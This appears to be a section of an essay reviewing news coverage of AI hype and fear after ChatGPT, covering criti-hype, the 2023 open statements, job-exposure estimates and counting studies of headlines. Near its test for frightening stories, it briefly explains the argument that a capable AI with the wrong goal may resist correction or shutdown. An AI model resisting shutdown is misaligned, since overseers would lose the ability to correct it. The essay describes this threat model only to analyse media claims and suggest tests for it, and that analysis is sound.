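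An experiment could test how claims of inevitability affect ordinary readers. One group would read that chatbots are coming to housing offices, and the other would read that the city council plans to buy one. Both groups would then say what the council should do. If fewer people in the first group suggested not buying a chatbot, that would be direct evidence that such claims make readers less likely to consider rejecting the technology.

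Companies plausibly benefit when customers believe they have no choice but to buy. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling likewise argue that interests in technology hide behind popular myths of determinism, according to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*. In *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2025) conclude from more than 1,200 pieces of digital content that the idea of a predetermined path is socially constructed. This helps explain where the idea comes from, but a forecast can still be correct even if it has social origins and a sponsor who benefits from it.

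Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, explain how talk of the future might shift power. They studied 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expected catastrophe, five by critics of both camps, and three presented several views. They argue that the enthusiasts and the catastrophists both present a single, fast-approaching future that people can only react to. Because this seems to leave no time for slow democratic decisions, they say, the response falls to experts and the companies themselves.

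The argument fits the enthusiasts better than the catastrophists. In one of the texts, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". Someone who thought AI's progress unstoppable would have no reason to write "if". The open letter of March 2023 also called on laboratories to pause, which makes sense only if they can. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues support their case with technical weaknesses of GPT-4, such as trouble with arithmetic. Later models have made much of that evidence obsolete, but their point about democracy does not depend on it, since voters may want a say over capable machines even more than over weak ones.

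Magalhães anticipates the objection that AI is hard to avoid. He agrees that the companies "have the power to push AI into our lives", but says this does not justify the newspapers' approach. Journalists could, and arguably should, have given more space to people who had long called for "radical resistance" to the way companies develop and introduce the technology.

The fair amount of space for such views depends on how many people held them and how good their arguments were, and without counts nobody can say how far the newspapers fell short. But the reply shows why a correct forecast is not a complete defence of the coverage. If the housing office is about to make Quill compulsory, a newspaper can accurately report that tenants will soon have to use it, but it should also mention that the council has yet to vote on the contract and that the tenants' union wants it rejected.

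## Fear of job loss and catastrophe, and whether it is hype

Critics of a technology can exaggerate its powers just as its sellers do. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on how to regulate AI that cannot do what its makers promise, explains the term as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about its target. According to the Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn't Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster*, hype and criti-hype both treat the technology as mind-blowing but differ in whether it is expected to improve our lives or ruin them. Vice, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast, said its own technology site was "often fond of" criti-hype.

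*To Be, Or Not To Be?* discusses a real case involving software that supposedly recognises people's emotions. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people do not all express emotions in the same way, so the software cannot do this reliably. A law based on Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but leave employers free to use it on job applicants. Such a law would also support the sellers' claim that the software works.

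Criticism is criti-hype only if the critic has accepted a false or unsupported claim. Merkley's worry qualifies because the software doesn't work. A critic who accepts a true claim about a powerful product is well informed, so an alarmed tone alone isn't enough to identify criti-hype.

### The two open statements of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. It listed Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, first among the prominent signatories. Fortune (2023) opened its report of 29 March with Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, who are more famous but know less about AI.

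Criticism reached the news within days. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, quoted objections from four researchers whose work the letter cited. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint statement, she and three co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put "Fearmongering" in its headline and quoted the points of agreement further down. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in a summary of the statement, blamed AI's harms on the people and corporations that deploy it.

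Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He denied that the campaign was meant to hold OpenAI back and said that Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute, did not help draft the letter.

On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton among more than 350 signatories. Popular Science was sceptical from the start, running the headline *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Bareis notes that in September the president of the European Commission, Ursula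 von der Leyen, repeated the phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

News coverage therefore reported the accusation of hype almost as soon as it reported the warnings, though it may still have frightened readers.

### Why critics call the warnings hype

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. The warnings flatter the product, because only a very powerful machine could destroy humanity.
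2. They come partly from people who sell it.
3. They draw attention away from harm that AI already does.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that predictions of doom credit AI with extraordinary powers and cast its makers as the heroes who will save us. This summary of the book comes from *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* by the science journalist Horgan, who goes further and compares AI moguls to mobsters who run a protection racket.

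In support of the second premise, critics can note that Altman and Hassabis signed the May statement. An article in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies less than dealing with the harms they already cause. Bareis adds that none of the companies paused their work.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list some of those harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Bareis thinks the two open statements pushed aside questions about misinformation and about how few companies control the models and data.

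The first premise fits some warnings much better than others. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about large language models. Fear of a machine that nobody has built yet is not praise for ChatGPT, though a hurried reader may miss the difference. Other warnings don't depend on an all-powerful machine. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, and the danger is in what people might do with the list.

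A flattering description of AI must also be untrue to count as exaggeration. In *AI Causes Real Harm*, Bender and Hanna deny that chatbots can reason and compare them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys. Later models are far more capable than that comparison implies, so some descriptions that sounded flattering in 2023 are now fair.

### What those who warn say in reply

People who warn of catastrophe mostly don't see themselves as part of the hype. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many of those the press calls "doomers" prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Their first reply is that many of them have nothing to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that academics, politicians and members of civil-society groups signed the May statement alongside the executives. Hinton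 left Google that month so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Bareis's list of prominent technology figures groups Hinton and Bengio with Musk and Altman, which makes it easy to overlook how different their interests are.

The warnings have since spread to politicians who have no product to promote. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. They may be right about the panel, but they cannot base their case against Sanders on the second premise.

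Companies can also profit when people dismiss the warnings. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which also sells AI, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. In California, large technology companies lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made AI developers liable for catastrophic harm. Their lobbying weakens the case that talk of danger simply serves the industry, although a company might like such talk when it is vague and still oppose a particular law.

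The motives behind a warning don't determine whether it is correct. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials were "appalled" at this advice, and the company's managers overruled their own experts.

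Price, a philosopher, concludes from such cases that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer one in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, is a better standard for AI. Even that may be too lax, since a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 800 expected deaths.

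One objection is that this rule would let anybody stop anything by imagining a bad enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem when the probabilities are tiny, but says the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That number is only a judgement, and respected researchers disagree with it. Price replies that anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs to be extremely sure.

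The argument is convincing about how governments and scientific journals should treat the risk, but it applies much less to how newspapers should write about it. An editor can take a 5% risk very seriously and still mislead readers with a headline that makes it sound like 90%. The comparison with Challenger is also imperfect. The engineers wanted to stop their own launch, whereas Altman signed the statement and kept releasing products, so his warning is weaker evidence than theirs, though it may still be true.

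### Whether fear of the future crowds out present harms

The third premise, often called the distraction argument, is the easiest of the three to test. Swoboda and colleagues break it into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies keep public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet, so that present harms get less attention.

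They find little support for this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than the warnings do. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that politicians could attend to present harms while people talked about extinction, but not what they would have done without that talk. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

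The two concerns can support each other. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the four researchers who criticised the pause letter to Reuters, had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that today's AI could make other existential dangers worse, for instance by affecting people's decisions about climate change or nuclear war. On that view, reducing present harm is one way to prevent a catastrophe.

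Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, from the United States and, in the second experiment, Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

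The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, and a dash means they reported no such result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
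| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right about readers, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is negative, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

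The first row partly supports the critics, since frightening headlines did make people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. But any successful warning, justified or not, would have the same effect.

The ratings are limited because a participant can worry about two things at once, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open whether it happens in funding, regulation and the choice of experts. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may help with discrimination but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

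Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy groups, tested campaign messages and concluded that people respond more to nearby harms, such as disruption to their jobs.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Forecasts of job loss are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because they usually come with figures and sometimes with dates. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks "within the next 12 to 18 months", according to a report that Currier (2026) quotes. Readers can check this forecast in August 2027, when the 18 months end.

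The job-loss stories of 2023 often relied on exposure studies, which estimate how much of people's work AI could affect. In the OpenAI study behind The Economist's chart article, researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By that measure, about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The researchers did not predict when employers would adopt the technology. They also did not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, though The Economist's headline was "ChatGPT could replace telemarketers, teachers and traders".

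In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They thought most jobs were only partly exposed, so AI was more likely to assist those workers than to replace them. The BBC kept the word "equivalent" in its headline but changed "expose" to "replace". Forbes reported that Goldman Sachs predicted 300 million jobs would be "lost or degraded".

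In estimates of jobs exposed to AI, "equivalent" refers to an amount of work, which may be spread across many people's jobs. Suppose a city's housing office has 40 caseworkers who each spend a quarter of their time writing letters, and Quill, the imaginary chatbot for tenants, could write all the letters. The exposed work is equivalent to ten full-time jobs (40 × ¼), although Quill could not do any caseworker's whole job. The city might dismiss ten people. It might also keep all 40 and clear a backlog of repairs, or find that tenants send more letters once letters are easy to write. A newspaper that reports "Quill to wipe out ten jobs" is treating an estimate about tasks as a prediction of what the city will decide. The headline "40 jobs at risk" would count every caseworker, though letters take up only a quarter of their time.

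Exposure figures can also leave out real harm. Bender and Hanna describe employers who lay people off from stable jobs, then rehire them at lower pay to correct the AI's output. The software isn't good enough to do the work alone, but the workers are still worse off. A worker can therefore fear losing a job to AI without believing that AI does it well, and a reporter who records that fear is not necessarily exaggerating what AI can do.

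### A test for frightening stories

Four questions help to tell a warning from hype:

1. **Source:** Who makes the claim, and what do they stand to gain or lose by it?
2. **Probability:** How likely do they think it is?
3. **Mechanism:** How would it happen, step by step?
4. **Refutation:** What would show that the claim is wrong?

Here are the answers for three of the claims above, judged only on the wording that reached readers:

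| | Extinction statement | Forbes headline on 300 million jobs | Suleyman's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Company heads and independent scientists | A bank | An executive whose company sells AI |
| Probability | None | None | None, but he sounds certain |
| Mechanism | None | AI, with no further steps | AI matches people at most professional tasks |
| Refutation | None | None, as there is no date | People still do most white-collar tasks in August 2027 |

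Of the three forecasts, Suleyman's comes from the source with the most obvious vested interest, yet it is the only one that events can clearly refute, so the source alone is a poor guide. A good answer to the fourth question doesn't make a forecast likely to come true either, and Suleyman may be badly wrong.

The extinction statement does worst, partly because its organisers wanted a sentence that people with different views could sign. Journalists could have supplied much of what it lacked by quoting the 5% estimate along with a researcher who thought it far too high, and by explaining the usual argument that people find it hard to specify what they want from a machine, and that a capable machine with the wrong goal may resist correction because it cannot reach that goal once switched off. Nobody can check a prediction of extinction by waiting for it, but researchers can test parts of that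 argument, for instance by checking whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown.

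## How much of the coverage was hyped

Individual examples show that newspapers printed some hype about AI, but not how common it was. Showing that requires counting, which several research teams have done in samples of about 200 to more than 30,000 articles. Some found mostly favourable coverage, while others found more warnings than anything else. The research is recent. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed articles published since 2020.

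### The year before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues are the only team that set out to measure hype itself. They collected 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whom the reporter cited. They also looked for hype rhetoric and its opposite, "disappointment rhetoric", which describes AI as falling short of earlier promises. The coders agreed well on the part of the sample that the researchers checked.

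Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but the three newspapers differed considerably. In The Wall Street Journal, 58% of articles stressed benefits and 27% stressed costs. The shares were 38% and 43% in The New York Times, and 29% and 50% in The Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal supplied almost half of the sample, so it largely determines the overall figures. Without it, costs dominated in 46% of the articles and benefits in 34%.

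An article can be favourable to AI without hyping it. Vicsek and colleagues found hype rhetoric in only a small number of articles, usually in one or two sentences connected with someone in the industry with a stake in the product. Disappointment rhetoric was more common and sometimes filled a whole article, as in a New York Times piece on the failed ambitions of Watson, IBM's AI system. Most articles contained neither kind of rhetoric. The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three, also ran articles mainly about AI hype. More than half of all articles mentioned things AI could not do well, and only five mentioned a fear of massive job losses.

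The tone of the articles varied widely with their sources. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed its benefits. Of the 41 that cited no such person, 12% did. Of those that cited both kinds of source, 46% did. University researchers who were developing the product counted as having a stake, since they too may hope for funding or be proud of their work.

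Some of this gap may come from the articles' subjects rather than their sources. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call its maker, while one covering police surveillance may have no product to ask about. Reporters also did not always accept what sources with a stake in the story told them. Of the New York Times articles that cited only such sources, 38% still stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure for The Wall Street Journal was 7%.

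The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show how the press covered the launch. It does show that three leading newspapers wrote about AI for a year without much hype. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that later studies also look for "doomsday hype", meaning very high expectations of AI's powers combined with predictions of catastrophe. They found little of it in their sample but thought it had grown after the launch.

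### Before and after the launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the launch with the six months after. Their 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites contained 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In their abstract they report a tenfold rise in media attention, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold. They found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase.

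The researchers analysed the sentences using frame semantics, a theory of meaning in which a "frame" is a type of situation with roles to fill, rather than a news frame. The verb "warn", for example, describes a situation with a speaker and a topic. In "Lawyers warned about Quill", the imaginary chatbot for tenants is the topic, while in "Quill warned tenants about damp", it is the speaker. Merely counting the word "warned" would miss this difference. Software trained on a database of such frames labelled all the sentences, and the researchers then picked out the frames related to danger, including those for weapons, crime and deception.

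The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the later articles mentioned AI more often and so had more chances to contain one. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share of the "warning" frame tripled.

The role of AI in these sentences changed even more. Some of them present AI as the remedy, such as software that detects fraud, so two of the researchers read 400 danger sentences, half from each period, and separately judged whether AI was the threat. Before the launch, one judged it the threat in 35% of the sentences and the other in 31%. After the launch, the figures were 64% and 67.5%. Together with the frame counts, this suggests that the share of talk about AI that presented it as dangerous grew by a factor of roughly two and a half.

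Many of the new dangers were concrete, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud. By one reader's count, the share of danger sentences that were vague, such as those that mentioned "AI risks" without explaining them, also about doubled, from 13% to 28%. A vague warning is more likely to be hype than a report about exam cheating, but Ryazanov and colleagues did not check whether any of the warnings went beyond the evidence.

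Two other signs of extravagant coverage did not increase after the launch. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a name for a hypothetical system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, came up in about 1.9% of the articles in both periods. Sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking like a person fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of the total. One reason is that journalists spent part of 2022 writing about what AI "thinks" celebrities will look like in old age. Those stories accounted for more than a fifth of such sentences before the launch and became less prominent afterward.

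*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) analysed 1,682 headlines from almost exactly the same twelve months. They came from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, but positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. Coverage can therefore be mainly favourable and still become gloomier, which resolves one apparent contradiction between the counting studies.

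Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety" because they thought positive and negative labels did not capture the problem. The index is meant to measure how far a headline presents AI as an alien force outside human control. It combines nine features, such as AI as the subject of the sentence, verbs that normally describe people, and uncertain talk about the future. After the launch, the index rose by 11% overall, with a 7% fall in national newspapers and a 61% rise in regional ones.

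The rise in the regional figure is less dramatic than it looks. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional newspaper, had the lowest score of the ten before the launch. The published growth rates imply that it supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines in that period but only about a third afterwards, so the regional average would have risen even if no newspaper had changed its writing. The index also treats simple wording and personal pronouns as signs of anxiety because they are common in clickbait. A headline such as "How you can use ChatGPT" has both but would alarm few readers.

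### Two opposite results from early 2023

Two studies of headlines, both covering the first three months of 2023, seem to contradict each other. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) covers 7,989 headlines from popular, mostly American and European outlets, dated from 23 November 2022 to 29 March 2023. Software classed 43% as positive, 38% as neutral and 19% as negative.

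For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) read 671 British newspaper headlines published between January and May 2023 and sorted them into themes that they developed as they read. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Another 173 (26%) explained what AI was or described a new product. Only 89 (13%) were about useful things AI could do, and 77 (11%) were about its failures and misuse. The rest were mostly jokes, journalists' experiments with chatbots, and headlines that fitted no theme.

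Much of the disagreement comes from the software. Karanouh used VADER, a program designed for social media posts, which scores a text mainly by adding up the values of its words. It classed "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. VADER's word list gives "intelligence" a positive value, so a headline can score higher just because it contains the term "artificial intelligence". Roe and Perkins would presumably have classed the same headline as impending danger.

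Karanouh noticed the problem, reread the headlines that contained the word "job", and found nearly twice as many negative ones as the software had. If the same correction applied to the whole sample, the negative share would rise from 19% to almost 38%, close to the British figure for impending danger. But the "job" headlines were only about 2% of the sample, and the subject attracts gloomy headlines, so the software probably classified the rest more accurately.

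The two samples also contained different kinds of text. The most frequent words in Karanouh's sample included "stock", "market", "launch" and "announces", which suggests it contained a lot of business news. "Post" and "council" each appeared about 200 times, probably because Forbes labels articles "Council Post" when they are written by members of its paid business networks rather than by its reporters.

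The timing of the samples also mattered. Karanouh's sample ends on 29 March, just as newspapers began reporting the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. More than half of Roe and Perkins's headlines date from April and May, when that letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Sam Altman's appearance before the US Senate were in the news.

Roe and Perkins conclude that the press often sensationalised AI. Some of their examples support this, such as "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Others are less clear. They classed a headline about Elon Musk's plan for a rival chatbot as impending danger because it mentioned his warning of "annihilation". Musk had given that warning, and the headline alone doesn't show whether the article helped readers to judge it. Roe and Perkins also report no measure of agreement between coders, although it must often have been hard to decide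 whether a headline described a danger or a failure.

### Later coverage

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found their tone mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were more favourable, and those about regulation and security were more reserved. The sample is a poor guide to legacy news, though, because about one item in eight (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and these are rarely neutral about the companies' products.

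Two other studies cover news up to the autumn of 2024. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to search 31,252 articles from six countries for effects of AI on people or society. About two thirds of the articles reported some effect, and 12,385 (40%) reported a harmful one. In the American articles about harm, the most common subjects were social, economic and environmental damage (37%) and deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks (31%). The failures and limits of AI systems, a category that includes loss of control, came up in 20%.

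Allaham and colleagues noticed that, within that last category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on machines that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones concentrated on chatbots with weak safeguards. A count of dangers adds the two together, but only the first kind of story could raise expectations of what AI can do, because it portrays AI as extremely powerful, while the second portrays it as working badly.

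*The Many Morals of AI*, by two researchers at McGill University, used language models to judge 8,924 articles about AI from 12 newspapers and broadcasters, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Unlike most of these studies, it also compared AI coverage with other news. In the four North American newspapers, an estimated 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles on other subjects. In China, India and the Middle East, the figure for AI was between 13% and 15%. If these estimates are right, North American coverage of AI was negative partly because North American news tends to be negative in general.

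The researchers drew the other articles from search results that mentioned AI but were mainly about something else. According to the published instructions, the language models judged how each story presents AI, not how negative the story is as a whole. This weakens the comparison, because it is unclear whether the 41% measures the general tone of the news or the tone of passing remarks about AI.

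Coverage from 2025 may have been more favourable. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, the media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 500 outlets and classed 57% as positive. Chief executives were the most visible group of commentators and the most consistently positive, which fits what Vicsek and colleagues found about sources with a vested interest. But Carma covered a different and much broader set of outlets than the earlier studies did, so the figure does not show that any newspaper's coverage became more favourable.

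### The studies side by side

Most of these researchers did not define hype. The fifth column of the table gives the definition they used or, if they had none, the measure closest to hype.

| Study | Outlets | Dates | Unit counted | Definition of hype, or nearest measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 full articles | Grand positive language plus rising attention | Little hype rhetoric; benefits dominate in 46%, costs in 37% |
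| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free news sites in the US, UK and India | May 2022 to May 2023 | 49,120 sentences from 5,846 articles | None; danger frames | In 37.7% of articles before the launch, 44.8% after |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Ten newspapers in five countries | June 2022 to May 2023 | 1,682 headlines | None; index of AI anxiety | Up 11% overall, down 7% in national newspapers |
| Karanouh | Popular outlets, mostly in the US and Europe | November 2022 to March 2023 | 7,989 headlines | None; positive and negative words | 43% positive, 19% negative |
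| Roe and Perkins | UK newspapers | January to May 2023 | 671 headlines | None; themes, including danger | 37% impending danger, 13% useful capabilities |
| Xian and colleagues | 703 outlets, including press-release services | January 2018 to November 2023 | 24,827 articles | None; tone | Mostly neutral to positive |
| *The Many Morals of AI* | 12 outlets in four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | 8,924 articles on AI | None; tone and moral of the story | 33% negative in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
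| Allaham and colleagues | Free news sites in six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 31,252 articles | None; harmful effects of AI | 40% report a harm |
| Carma, reported by Middle East AI News | 500 outlets worldwide | January to December 2025 | 12,000 articles | None; tone | 57% positive |

### Why the results differ

The estimate depends most on whether fear counts as hype. Roe and Perkins sorted their headlines finely enough to compare both definitions. If only enthusiasm counts, the hype would be among the 89 headlines about useful capabilities, 13% of the sample. If dread also counts, as it does for Pedersen, the 248 headlines about impending danger bring the share to as much as 50%. Both figures are generous because many of those headlines were probably accurate, although a headline that merely explained a new product could also contain hype. Even so, including dread almost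 quadruples the figure for the same sample.

Studies of headlines tend to find stronger language than studies of full articles, because an editor has about a dozen words to attract a reader and usually no room for a caveat. Researchers like headlines because they are easy to collect in bulk. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, uses 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Many people read only the headline, so headlines are relevant evidence of what the public saw. They are weaker evidence of what journalists wrote, because a careful article can have a frightening headline, as several stories about Facebook's bargaining bots did in 2017.

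Few of the studies separate news reports from opinion. Vicsek and colleagues quote guest essays as well as reporting, and more than half of the articles Pedersen used as illustrations were commentary. Opinion does not always add hype. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, studied 836 English and 826 Spanish articles up to July 2024. They found warnings of extinction alongside essays that denied AI was intelligent, including Noam Chomsky's *The false promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times. A newspaper that printed both kinds of essay would look alarmist or sceptical depending on what a study counted.

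A common set of categories would make the results easier to compare. Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*: what the technology is, how new it is, what using it is like, and whether it is good or bad. She applied them to British coverage of generative AI. These categories would at least separate newness from whether the technology is good or bad, which a measure of tone combines. For example, "the first chatbot to pass a law exam" is a statement about newness that a reader may find thrilling or dreadful.

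### What holds under every definition

Every study that compared coverage of AI before and after ChatGPT's launch found a steep rise. This rise in volume affected readers more than most of the changes in the proportions of different kinds of coverage did. On the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, articles with at least one danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377, while articles without one rose from about 82 a month to 465. A general news reader would have seen far more alarming coverage of AI than before, and also far more that was not alarming.

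Warnings took up a larger share of the coverage in the six months after the launch. The two teams that compared the periods directly both found this increase, although one studied sentences on popular free websites and the other studied headlines from newspapers in four languages. Scholars have no reason to doubt the increase, but they will interpret it differently depending on whether they count fear as hype.

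Newspapers also differed from one another, and the same newspaper printed enthusiasm, fear, plain explanation and jokes. Magalhães and Smit found a similar mixture, according to the University of Manchester. None of the counts shows that most of the coverage was hyped, because neither a positive tone nor a warning is hype in itself.

None of these studies compared the claims in the articles with the evidence for them. The share of coverage that was hyped in the everyday sense, which the argument against the press depends on, is therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate it, for example, by drawing 300 claims about AI at random from news reports of early 2023, removing the names of the newspapers, and asking specialists to judge each claim by what people knew at the time. They would have to do the same for the previous year to find out whether the launch made any difference.

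Until someone does this, the article counts are not enough to show that the coverage was hype. A much safer conclusion is that newspapers printed more exaggerated claims about AI after the launch than before. They published more than six times as many articles, so this would be false only if the exaggerated share had fallen by more than five sixths, and nothing in the counts suggests so large a drop.

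## Why newsrooms produce hyped stories

Some exaggerated claims about AI reach readers almost unchanged, partly because of reporting habits that are older than AI. In *Selling Science*, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that journalists often promote new science instead of investigating it. In her account, they write about races and breakthroughs, and gradually adopt the outlook of the scientists they rely on, who want good publicity because it attracts funding. Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues (2025), in *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, draw on her argument to explain AI coverage. They also note that she saw American reporters becoming more sceptical in the 1990s, so these habits can change.

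### One launch, from announcement to headline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company kept it out of general release and organised Project Glasswing, a defensive programme with large technology and security companies. The launch was real, but the newspaper in this table is imaginary:

| Stage | What happens | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
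| Announcement | Anthropic picks the day and publishes its own account of what the model can do | A launch timed and staged by the company |
| Assignment | The newspaper has cut its technology desk, so a business reporter gets the story | Scarce technical knowledge |
| Interviews | Everyone who has used the model works for Anthropic or one of its partners | Sources with a stake |
| Deadline | The editor wants the story in two hours, because rivals are writing it too | Speed |
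| Headline | The editor prefers "The AI too dangerous to release" to "AI company limits access to new model" | Headline incentives |
| Second wave | Other outlets see the story spreading and write their own versions of it | Copying |
| Aftermath | The publisher is negotiating a deal with an AI company, and no editor asks for a more critical follow-up | The publisher's own interest in AI |

All of these steps can happen without anyone lying, and the headline may even be accurate, but nobody at the newspaper can tell whether it is. Any reporter could test ChatGPT for mistakes the day it launched, whereas outsiders could not use Mythos Preview. Withholding a model that might help criminals can be responsible, but it is also excellent publicity, because readers will assume that a withheld model is powerful.

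### Why launches dominate the news

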